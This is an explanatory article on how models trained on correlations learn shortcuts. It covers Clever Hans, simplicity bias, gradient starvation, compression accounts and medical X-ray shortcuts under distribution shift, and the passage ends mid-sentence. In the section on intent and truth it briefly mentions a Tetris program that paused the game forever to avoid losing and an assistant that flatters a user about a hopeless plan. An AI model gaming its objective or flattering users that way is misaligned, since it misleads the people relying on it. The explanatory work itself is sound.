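# Why AI models that learn from correlations can seem to understand intent and truth

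## What does it mean for a model to learn from correlations?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that someone wrote out. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the answers that accompany the examples, and the program ends up using whatever patterns in the data help with that. Image classifiers, chatbots and coding agents all come from procedures of this kind. Many now answer so well that people credit them with knowing what a user meant or what is true, or with understanding the subject. Whether good answers justify that credit is an old question. In 1904, psychologists in Berlin had to settle a version of it for a horse that answered arithmetic problems correctly.

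### Clever Hans

The horse, Hans, belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had tried to teach him arithmetic, reading, the calendar and the musical scale. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, and most of them were right. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, found none of the trickery that many suspected.

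In *Clever Hans* (1911), Oskar Pfungst describes how he worked out what was going on by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

To test number reading, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present had seen it, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 when he was given the same sums by questioners who knew the answers. He also got 4 of 14 calendar dates right, but his keeper was standing by and knew those four.

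Then came the blinders. With the questioner in view Hans was right 89% of the time, and with the questioner out of view 6% of the time, which was two answers in 35. (Smaller blinders had given muddled results, because Hans could peer round them, and a newspaper had duly reported that he could answer without seeing.)

Hans needed to see the questioner's posture. People who asked him a question leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and he started tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. They made both movements without realizing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Von Osten also leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, which made Hans tap faster. Admirers had taken the faster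 tapping for intelligence.

Hans had still learned something real. He had learned to start tapping when his questioner leaned forward and to stop when the questioner's head came up. Correct answers earned him bread or a carrot, and in that courtyard this rule earned about as many rewards as knowing arithmetic would have, so nobody could have told from the rewards alone which he was using.

### Cows, camels and the loss

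Training a model has the same structure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that must tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, where most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert. Each photograph is an input, and its label is the word "cow" or "camel" that a person has attached to it. A feature is any property of the input that the model can use to make its prediction, such as a hump or the colour of the ground. The model's weights are numbers that set how much each feature counts. The loss is a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training changes the weights to make the loss smaller.

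It helps to do this once by hand. Suppose a toy model has only two features: *green*, which is 1 on grass and 0 on sand, and *hump*, which is 1 if there is a hump and 0 if not. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability *p* that the animal is a cow, using *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The loss on a photograph is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With both weights at zero, every photograph gets *p* = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The standard adjustment after each photograph, taking a step size of 1, is

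new weight = old weight + (*y* − *p*) × feature

where *y* is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Start with a cow on grass. The weight on *green* goes from 0 to 0.5, the probability of "cow" for that picture rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Next, a camel on sand: the weight on *hump* goes from 0 to −0.5. After two photographs the model relies on grass exactly as heavily as on humps. Give it a camel that has wandered into a meadow and the two weights cancel, leaving a coin toss.

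The adjustment uses only the right answer (*y*), the model's current prediction (*p*) and the feature. It has no term for *why* the animal is a cow, so grass is treated the same way as anatomy. If one model relied on colour and another on shape, but both gave the same probabilities on every training photograph, their losses would be identical. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and work out their own features from raw pixels, so there is no input labelled "green" that somebody could delete.

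Something like this happens with real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, put pictures of cows through a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. Their experiment with automatic wildlife cameras is better evidence than a few photographs. A classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from the camera sites in its training data and 41% from new sites in the same region.

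### Which correlations are the trouble?

A correlation is a statistical association between two things, whatever its cause. Grass correlates with the label "cow" because farmers keep cows on grass. The outline of a cow also correlates with the label, and to the model it is just another correlation. The two differ in how well they hold in new settings. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Here, a spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but not in the settings where the model is meant to work. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends partly on where the model will be used. Someone who only ever sorted photographs from the same farm and the same desert could use the colour rule for years without noticing a problem.

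The intended rule is the one the designers wanted the model to learn, which for cows and camels is presumably to go by the animal. A shortcut is a rule based on a spurious correlation, so it scores well in training but fails elsewhere. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to group many separate failures. As a simple example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its performance dropped to random guessing on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to go by position.

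At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the *intended* rule is a human judgement, which the network could not infer from the data. People forget that they chose shape because it seems so obvious to them.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that separate groups of researchers study the same problem under names like "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", and mostly cite work from their own group. Its examples include an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

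It would be a mistake to conclude from all this that correlations are the flaw and that a better system would do without them. Learning from data *is* finding out what goes with what. A doctor who has seen many cases of measles and recognises the rash is using a correlation, and a good one. Most of what a well-trained model picks up is reliable in the same way, or it would be useless the moment it left the laboratory. The difficulty is that the reliable and the spurious arrive mixed together, and the loss gives them the same credit. (Why training so often settles on the flimsier of the two has a good deal to do with which is easier to learn.)

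### The same account for a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

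- Canberra: 0.62
- Sydney: 0.21
- a: 0.04

The remaining 0.13 is spread thinly over all the other tokens. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training a language model involves the same parts as the cow example. The input is the text so far, and the label is whatever token came next in the document. Nobody has to label anything by hand, so developers can train on enormous amounts of text. The loss is again −ln of the probability given to the label. If the document continues with "Canberra", the loss is 0.48. If it mistakenly continues with "Sydney", the loss is 1.56, and the adjustment that follows makes "Sydney" *more* likely next time. The model is learning to match the documents, and over many of them the correct answer will usually end up more likely because more people get it right in print than wrong.

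Text also contains shortcuts like the green pasture. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey by Song, Li and colleagues, describes models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by how many words the two share. This often works, since a sentence that follows from another tends to be about the same things. It fails for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which use the same words but describe different events.

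In the first stage, pretraining, a model trains on a large body of text. The resulting model continues documents, so it may follow a question with a list of further questions. Post-training shapes this model into an assistant or agent. Keller and Eisenmann describe three common ingredients: examples of instructions and good responses to them, ratings from people who judge the model's outputs, and training to write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. In one recent case, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the AI company Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 5 on public and proprietary data, some of it written by other models, and then fine-tuned it to follow values set out in a document the company calls a constitution.

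"It just predicts the next word" is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't adequately explain how a current system came to behave as it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, to techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Still, like a label, a reward such as a rater's approval or a tick for a correct final answer records that the output was good, but not what made it good.

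### Intent, truth and understanding

When a model answers well, there are three different things one might conclude, and people tend to run them together.

A model that learns from correlations can seem to grasp intent, which here means what a person wants from a system. That may differ from what they literally asked for or from what the training rewarded. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. This fully satisfied the scoring rule without doing what was intended.

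Another is that the model tracks the facts, meaning that its answer would have been different if the facts had been different. Hans's taps depended on the answer the questioner expected, which was the true answer as long as the questioner added correctly. When Pfungst's trick with 3 plus 4 made the expected answer differ from the true one, the horse tapped the expected answer.

The last possibility is that the model understands the subject. People disagree about what understanding requires, but it should at least involve being able to apply knowledge of the subject to unfamiliar kinds of questions.

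Inferring what someone wants, stating what is true and understanding a subject can each occur without the others. An assistant that praises a hopeless business plan may have inferred its user's wishes very well while telling them something false. A printed table of capital cities can be correct on every line, though it has no understanding of geography. A good chemist can misread an exam question. A model could therefore do well on one of the three and badly on another, so evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the others.

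Because the loss doesn't capture the reasons behind a model's answers, a low loss is compatible with a shortcut, but it is equally compatible with the intended rule or with something more elaborate than the designers had in mind. Sceptics sometimes overlook this. Keller and Eisenmann use it against the argument that a system with so simple a training objective can't be doing anything sophisticated inside. They note that evolution selects for little beyond survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy doesn't show that any particular model understands anything, but it does mean that the training objective alone can't settle the question. Somebody has to do what Pfungst did and change the information available to the system to see whether its answers change.

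## Why does training favour a shortcut over the intended rule?

At least three rules fitted the pictures of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, but far more rules can fit a set of training data. A task with seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible combinations of inputs. If the answer is also yes or no, a rule assigns one of two answers to each combination, so there are 2^128 possible rules. If the training data cover 64 of the combinations, a rule that gets all 64 right can give any answers for the other 64. That leaves 2^64 rules, about 18 billion billion, with a perfect score on the training data.

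Of all the rules that fit the training data perfectly, half answer yes and half answer no on any combination missing from the data. A model that picked one of these rules at random would do no better than a coin toss on new cases. Trained networks usually do far better, so something besides the data must determine which rule they learn. The network's design and the way training adjusts it do this together, and both favour simple rules.

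Networks favour simple rules even before training begins. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied tasks of this kind in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). For the paper's 2023 version, they gave ten-layer networks random weights a hundred million times and recorded which rule resulted each time. An individual rule came up far more often if its list of answers was regular enough to compress well.

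### Simplicity bias

Researchers call the tendency of standard training to find simple rules *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If every positive example lies to the right of zero along one feature and every negative example to the left, one cut separates them. If positives and negatives alternate in five blocks along another feature, separating them takes four cuts. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the first is simpler.

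Shah and colleagues then trained networks on data with one single-cut feature and 249 five-block features, any one of which was enough to predict the label. To find out which features a network used, they scrambled a feature by randomly swapping its values between examples, so that it carried no information about the label. Scrambling all 249 complex features didn't change the network's performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex features weren't too hard for them to learn.

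The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks got every answer right by using the digit and ignoring the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the vehicles.

In the cases so far, the simple and complex features were equally accurate, and the networks used the simple one. In a further experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones 100%, but the networks still relied on the simple one. They scored about 95% on new data, although a more accurate rule was available in the same examples.

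Later work suggests that networks can learn a complex feature even when they favour a simpler one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-vehicle pictures and reports that the strongest components inside the trained networks do respond to the vehicle half, so a network can evidently learn a feature that has no visible effect on its answers. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed the task so that the digit alone was no longer enough. A "1" now went with either a car or a cat. The network learned to use the digit to narrow the choice to two and the picture to choose between them. When Du put a "1" next to a dog, a combination absent from training, the network nearly always answered "cat". So the network does learn the complex feature when the simple one leaves errors, but it stays subordinate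 to the simple one. Du warns that such a clean hierarchy may be hard to find outside synthetic data.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ordinary photographs to recognise fabrics, types of ground and diseased tissue, where the useful information is in fine texture. The networks relied mostly on a few very smooth variations across the image, such as shading and camera effects. When the researchers removed these variations from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%, even on test images of the same kind as the training images. The gain was only 0.6% on a standard collection of images of everyday objects, so the size of the problem varies a lot with the task. Among large pretrained models, one with 840 million weights largely avoided the shortcut, while others still relied on it.

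Researchers also disagree on what makes a feature simple. Besides counting pieces of a boundary, they have proposed measuring smoothness, the number of weights needed and the length of the shortest program. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) avoids this dispute by separating how often a feature matches the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can learn it (its availability). A shortcut is typically less predictive than the intended rule but more available. In Paren's tests, transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, handled noisy labels well but had trouble learning complicated features, even with plenty of data. Plainer networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so design may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that it affects the strength of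 the bias.

### Gradient starvation

Training can pass over a feature that predicts perfectly because of the way the loss works, according to *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020). The gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that most quickly lowers the loss. Once the network has used one feature to bring the loss down, the gradient is tiny, so the network learns little about other features.

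The cow-and-camel arithmetic from the previous section shows how training comes to favour a shortcut. Suppose a model has two features, *ground* and *shape*, and both always indicate the right animal. For a cow, *ground* is 3 and *shape* is 1; for a camel, they are −3 and −1. *Ground* has larger values because the ground fills more of the picture. Both weights start at zero, and each adjustment adds (*y* − *p*) × feature to that feature's weight.

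On the first cow, *p* is 0.5, so the error *y* − *p* is 0.5. The weight on *ground* rises to 1.5 and the weight on *shape* to 0.5. The score for the next cow is 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, which gives *p* = 0.993 and an error of 0.007. The second adjustment therefore raises the weight on *shape* by 0.007. If *shape* had been the only feature, that adjustment would have been 0.378, over fifty times as large. After ten pictures the weight on *shape* is 0.55, compared with 2.26 if the model had trained on *shape* alone.

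Nothing in this example is wrong with the shape feature. It simply has no errors left to correct.

Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens when two overlapping features differ in strength and the loss is the usual −ln of the probability given to the right label. The proof assumes two classes, a small overlap, and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a related method and reaches a compatible result. It finds that shortcut features that dominate most of the examples are learned faster and still contribute more to the output once training has settled.

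Pezeshki and colleagues borrow the thought experiment of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn chess, since the book contains everything it would need, or it could learn to follow the arrows. Following the arrows is easier to learn, and once the network does this, it gets every position right and has no errors left to learn from.

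They also ran a test with coloured digits, in which a model trained in the ordinary way reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% once the link between colour and label was reversed. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits. Shape could therefore predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it about 85% of the time in training. Using colour would have improved training accuracy even for a learner with no simplicity bias.

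### A case that can be followed all the way through

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, remove this ambiguity by making the intended rule perfect and the shortcut imperfect. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.) Every example is a list of *d* inputs, each either +1 or −1. The label is

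*y* = −*x*₁*x*₂

so it is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. Programmers know this rule as exclusive-or, or XOR. The third input, *x*₃, is the shortcut. It agrees with *y* in a share 1 − λ of cases, where λ is the share of exceptions. The other inputs are coin flips.

With λ = 0.1, a thousand examples would look like this on average:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y* | Examples with *x*₃ = +1 | Examples with *x*₃ = −1 |
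|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 225 | 25 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 225 | 25 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 25 | 225 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 25 | 225 |

Predicting *y* from *x*₃ alone gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, so the correlation between them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When *x*₁ is +1, the label *y* is +1 in 250 cases and −1 in 250, so *x*₁ has zero correlation with *y*. The same is true of *x*₂. Together, *x*₁ and *x*₂ determine the label completely, but neither helps a model predict it without the other.

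The network in the proof has one layer of units between input and output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each unit also has an output weight, which sets how its result counts towards the answer. All the weights start out small and random.

At first the output is close to zero for every example, so all the examples have about the same error, and each weight changes according to how its input correlates with the label. In some units the weight on *x*₃ starts with the wrong sign for that unit's output weight. During a very short opening phase, training pushes it through zero to the right sign.

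The weights on *x*₃ then grow roughly exponentially, because each step increases them by an amount proportional to their current size plus a small constant. The XOR weights, meaning the combinations of weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ that give the right answer, grow at a comparable rate, but their constant is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*, which would be 10 for a hundred inputs. Nothing is suppressing the XOR weights yet, and they lag only because of this smaller constant. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is *x*₃ on almost every example.

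Starvation begins with most of the training run still to come. The network is now right, with growing confidence, on every example where *x*₃ agrees with the label, so those examples contribute less and less error. On the exceptions it is wrong by about the same margin, but there are too few of them to make up for the shrinking error on the rest. The *x*₃ weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

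The theorem describes the network after about as many training steps as would be enough to learn XOR without *x*₃. As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where *x*₃ agrees with the label and to 0 on the exceptions, where random guessing would be right half the time.

The theorem's most important condition is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, so the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. It also requires small starting weights, a small step size, enough units and large batches. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed λ of 0.1, but LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated that case with 100 inputs and 10 units and saw the same phases, with *x*₃ dominant and the XOR weights held down. Their proof covers only this shallow type of network, inputs of ±1, fresh examples at every step, and a single shortcut competing with a single intended rule, though real data may contain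 many of each.

The network can also learn XOR if the exceptions are common enough. The weights on *x*₃ stop growing when the network gives *x*₃'s answer a probability of 1 − λ, which is how often that answer is right. The exceptions still produce errors that *x*₃ can't remove, so the XOR weights keep compounding. In simulations with a larger λ, several units picked up XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually got both groups right. Some units specialised in XOR, while others kept responding to the shortcut, *x*₃.

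For an idealised network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar give a formula for how long the XOR weight takes to overtake the shortcut:

time = ln(√γ / *w*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

*w* is the starting size of the XOR weight, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If *w* is 0.001, the wait is about 18 when one example in ten is an exception, 84 when it is one in a hundred and 571 when it is one in a thousand. The fewer exceptions there are, the longer training must continue before the model follows the intended rule, and a developer who stops before then will get a model that uses the shortcut.

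### The price of a longer rule

These dynamics explain the order in which a network learns things. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression to work out which rule a network should settle on for a given amount of data.

Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a rule, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. A crude rule is short but needs many corrections. An exact rule needs none, but describing it takes longer. For *N* examples the total is

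total bits = length of the rule + *N* × average cost of its errors

The loss on an example, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gives to the correct label.

Suppose a 10-bit shortcut is wrong 10% of the time and a 200-bit rule is always right. The shortcut gives its answer a probability of 0.9, so encoding the correct answer takes 0.152 bits when the shortcut is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong, an average of 0.469 bits per example. With 100 examples, the shortcut takes 10 + 46.9 = 56.9 bits and the exact rule takes 200, so the shortcut is the better description of the data. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut takes 479 bits and the exact rule still takes 200. The exact rule is 190 bits longer than the shortcut, so it becomes the better description after 190 ÷ 0.469, or about 405 examples.

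If the shortcut were wrong only 1% of the time, its errors would take 0.081 bits per example to encode, and the switch would come at about 2,350 examples. As in the XOR model, a more accurate shortcut is harder to replace. Using the shortcut below the switching point isn't a malfunction, since someone with 100 examples and no other knowledge would have little reason to believe in the 200-bit rule.

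Nobody can measure the true length of a rule inside a network. Marty and colleagues estimate it by training networks on larger and larger samples that contain only one useful feature, then adding up how much worse the predictions are at each sample size than at the largest. A rule that a network learns from a few examples therefore counts as short, which makes "simple" mean almost the same as "quick to learn". The theory then uses how networks learn each feature separately to predict which one they will rely on when the features compete.

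The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, while those trained on larger samples relied on shape. More data helped here because, with more examples, the shortcut's errors added too much to the total training loss.

The second version had the opposite result. Shape now gave the right label only 85% of the time. Each image also carried a watermark, a pattern of dots down one edge that showed which of two groups the image belonged to. Colour indicated opposite labels in the two groups, so it was useless alone, but watermark and colour together gave the label exactly. Using them meant memorising 50 patterns for each group. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with a lot of data they switched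 to the watermarks, which would not help on images from anywhere else. More data hurt because it made the longer rule's extra accuracy on the training images outweigh its length.

The common advice to collect more examples can be good when the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, but bad when the shortcut is more complicated and predicts better. In the second case, the new examples need to come from new settings, because a million more images with the same watermarks would only make training favour memorising the watermarks more strongly.

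The predicted and observed switching points correlated strongly (0.976) across many settings of the noise and the number of watermarks, but the test used small networks and toy images. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features and that the learner jumps from one rule to another, whereas the networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of rules near the switching point.

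Ordinary training may act like a compressor, even without an explicit requirement to keep the rule short, partly because developers commonly penalise large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small amounts to a very strong preference for rules that a short program could compute. But training can stop well short of the best compression, so it may miss an exact rule even when that rule compresses the data well enough to justify its length. Paren found that, with a fixed number of training steps, giving transformers more distinct examples could slow their learning so much that they ended up less accurate. Allowing more steps for larger datasets shrank the effect but didn't remove it.

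### When simplicity helps

Simplicity bias is a large part of why networks work on new data at all, so it is not just a defect to remove. Complicated rules vastly outnumber simple ones. Nearly all of the 2^64 rules that perfectly fitted half of the seven-input task are patternless lists of answers, so a learner without a strong preference for simple rules would almost always end up with a useless one.

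Mingard and colleagues tested how strong the preference for simple rules has to be. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, and in ordinary networks the bias towards simple rules is just strong enough to cancel that growth. When the researchers weakened the bias by making the random starting weights larger, individual simple rules were still more likely than individual complex ones, but there were so many complex rules that together they were more likely. They argue that the structure in real data matters too, because a preference for simple rules wouldn't help if the data had no regular patterns.

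Starvation can also help. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the strongest feature in training is also reliable in use, failing to learn the weaker ones protects the network from fitting accidental patterns in the sample. In the watermark experiment, for example, only simplicity bias kept the networks relying on the shape of the digits for a while.

So the bias helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data well, and does harm when a simpler rule fits nearly as well. The training score doesn't show which case applies, but the difficulty of the task gives a hint. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems like vision probably have no trivial solution, because evolution took millions of years to solve them and engineers have failed to solve them for decades. If a very small network appears to have solved such a problem, even on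 unseen test data, the most likely explanation is that the dataset contains a shortcut.

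## What happens to a model's guesses when the setting changes?

A shortcut works as long as new cases resemble the training data. The network that sorted stars from moons by position kept getting new pictures right until the researchers moved the shapes. Shortcuts are exposed by distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. The "distribution" is how often each combination of input and correct label occurs, and it can change in several ways.

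Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Clinics use different cameras, so a photograph can differ from the ones the network was trained on even though the disease is the same.

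The base rate of a label, or how common it is, can also change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers set the threshold of a network trained at Mount Sinai so that it caught 95% of the pneumonia cases at each site. Of the X-rays it flagged, 48% showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.4% at the NIH.

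Most of that collapse is arithmetic. At Mount Sinai the network wrongly flagged 57% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Suppose it had done exactly as well at the NIH. Out of 10,000 X-rays there, 120 show pneumonia, and it would have flagged 114 of them along with about 5,600 of the others, so only 2% of its flags would have been right. (It actually did somewhat worse on the NIH images, which accounts for the rest.)

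A shortcut fails when the relation between a feature and the label changes, as when a cow appears on a beach instead of grass. In practice, several kinds of change happen at once. A new hospital has different machines, patients and labelling habits, and it can be hard to tell which difference lowered a model's score.

### A marker that stops working

Suppose hospital A puts a small tag in the corner of an X-ray when its doctors already suspect a certain disease. The tag matches the disease in 95% of cases, meaning it is present when the patient has the disease and absent when they don't. A shadow on the lung, which doctors are trained to look for, matches the disease in 90% of cases at any hospital. Hospital B uses the same tags for something else, so there the tag matches the disease only 50% of the time.

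Take 1,000 patients at each hospital, half of them ill, and assume that the tag's errors have nothing to do with the shadow's:

| Tag | Shadow | Patients at A | Patients at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 | 450 |
| right | wrong | 95 | 50 |
| wrong | right | 45 | 450 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 50 |

Going by the tag gives 950 right answers at A and 500 at B. Going by the shadow gives 900 at both.

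A model that minimizes the loss at A will use both features and weigh each by its reliability. The tag contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the score and the shadow contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If they point the same way, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. If they disagree, the difference is 0.75 in favor of the tag's answer, which corresponds to a probability of 68%. The model therefore always chooses the answer the tag points to, and the shadow only changes its confidence.

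At A, the model's confidence averages 95%, and it is right 95% of the time. At B, the tag and the shadow agree for half the patients, so the model's confidence averages about 84%, but it is right 50% of the time. A doctor at B could not tell from the model's output that anything had changed.

Developers normally set aside some of their data before training and test the finished model on it. This held-out test is good at catching a model that has only memorised its training examples. But here the held-out patients also come from A, and the tag is right for 95% of them too. Testing more patients from A would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't measure the model's accuracy at B, which is the share of B's patients for whom the tag is right. If the developers used the held-out test to choose between this model and one that used only the shadow, they would choose the model that is less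 accurate at B.

If they suspected the tag, they could split the held-out patients by whether the tag was right, and they would see that the model got all 50 exceptions wrong. But this works only if someone thinks to check the tag and the held-out patients include some exceptions.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

The X-rays in Zech's study contained a real version of the tag. The study measures performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two sites, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network, which was not used in training.

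When tested on each of its training sites separately, that network scored 0.805 and 0.733. It ranked patients much better when the two sites were combined, because it could then use the hospital as a clue. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined set. Another network could tell which of the two sites an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right helped identify the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

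To check whether the difference in base rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sites had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

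The results without this engineering are less dramatic. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise. Networks trained at a single site did about as well in Indiana as at the site where they were trained. The jointly trained network had the highest Indiana score of the three, but pooling the hospitals had made its held-out score a poor forecast of how it would do there.

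Two years later, research groups were reporting networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different collections. They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore perfectly predicted the label. They built a second dataset from Spanish collections, with both positives and negatives from the Valencia region.

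*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), the later account, reports AUCs above 0.99 when a network was tested on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The researchers found this gap with all ten network designs they tried. Using the Spanish data, which they had expected to be safer, didn't prevent it.

A network can score lower elsewhere because the task has changed, so a lower score doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. X-rays in journal figures probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. So the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap in scores remained. They then swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images.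 This shifted the network's estimate towards the group that the marker came from, and the shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Testing at a second hospital isn't a complete safeguard either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If men were more often positive in both, a network could use sex as a clue and keep part of its score at the new hospital without using any evidence from the lungs. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

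How data are collected can affect the shortcuts they contain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in one popular open COVID-19 dataset and none in three that medical professionals had curated, though this rules out only the shortcuts the researchers looked for. Data can also shift within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two groups of patients from the same institution, the second of which extended eleven months later than the first. The AUC was 0.76 for the first group and 0.67 for the second.

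### Equal scores, different models

In the tag example, every training run would go wrong in the same way, because using the tag gives the best held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different failure, in which training could have produced a model that works in the new setting but happened not to. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

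Their simplest illustration is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/*D*

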